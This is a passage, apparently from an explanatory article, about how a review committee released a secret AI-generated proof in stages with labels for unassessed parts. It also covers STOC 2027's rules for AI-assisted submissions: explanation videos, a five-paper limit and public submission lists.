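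The review was controversial because the committee kept the material private while it worked, and mathematicians wanted to examine the proof themselves. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported on 5 November that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week but would withhold a further 1,147 pages. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee announced the first release on 9 November, though part of the proof was still missing.

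On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, labelling the items it hadn't assessed and noting any problems it already knew about. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful, because readers then receive a proof together with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that the wider physics community should set such a policy, not the group that applies it. The labels seem a reasonable compromise. They let outside experts start work immediately and make it harder to mistake publication for approval.

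### Asking authors to explain

Conferences and journals face a similar problem when people submit AI-generated proofs under their own names. The program committee of STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now requires a video of an author explaining the work, limits each author to five submissions, and makes submissions public under the authors' names.

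A video shows reviewers whether at least one person can explain the main ideas of a proof, but it isn't evidence of who found the proof, because authors may still use AI. The public list gives authors a reason to check a paper before they submit it. A Lean proof would make reviewers more certain that the theorem is true, but they would still have to judge whether its ideas are new and useful to other researchers.
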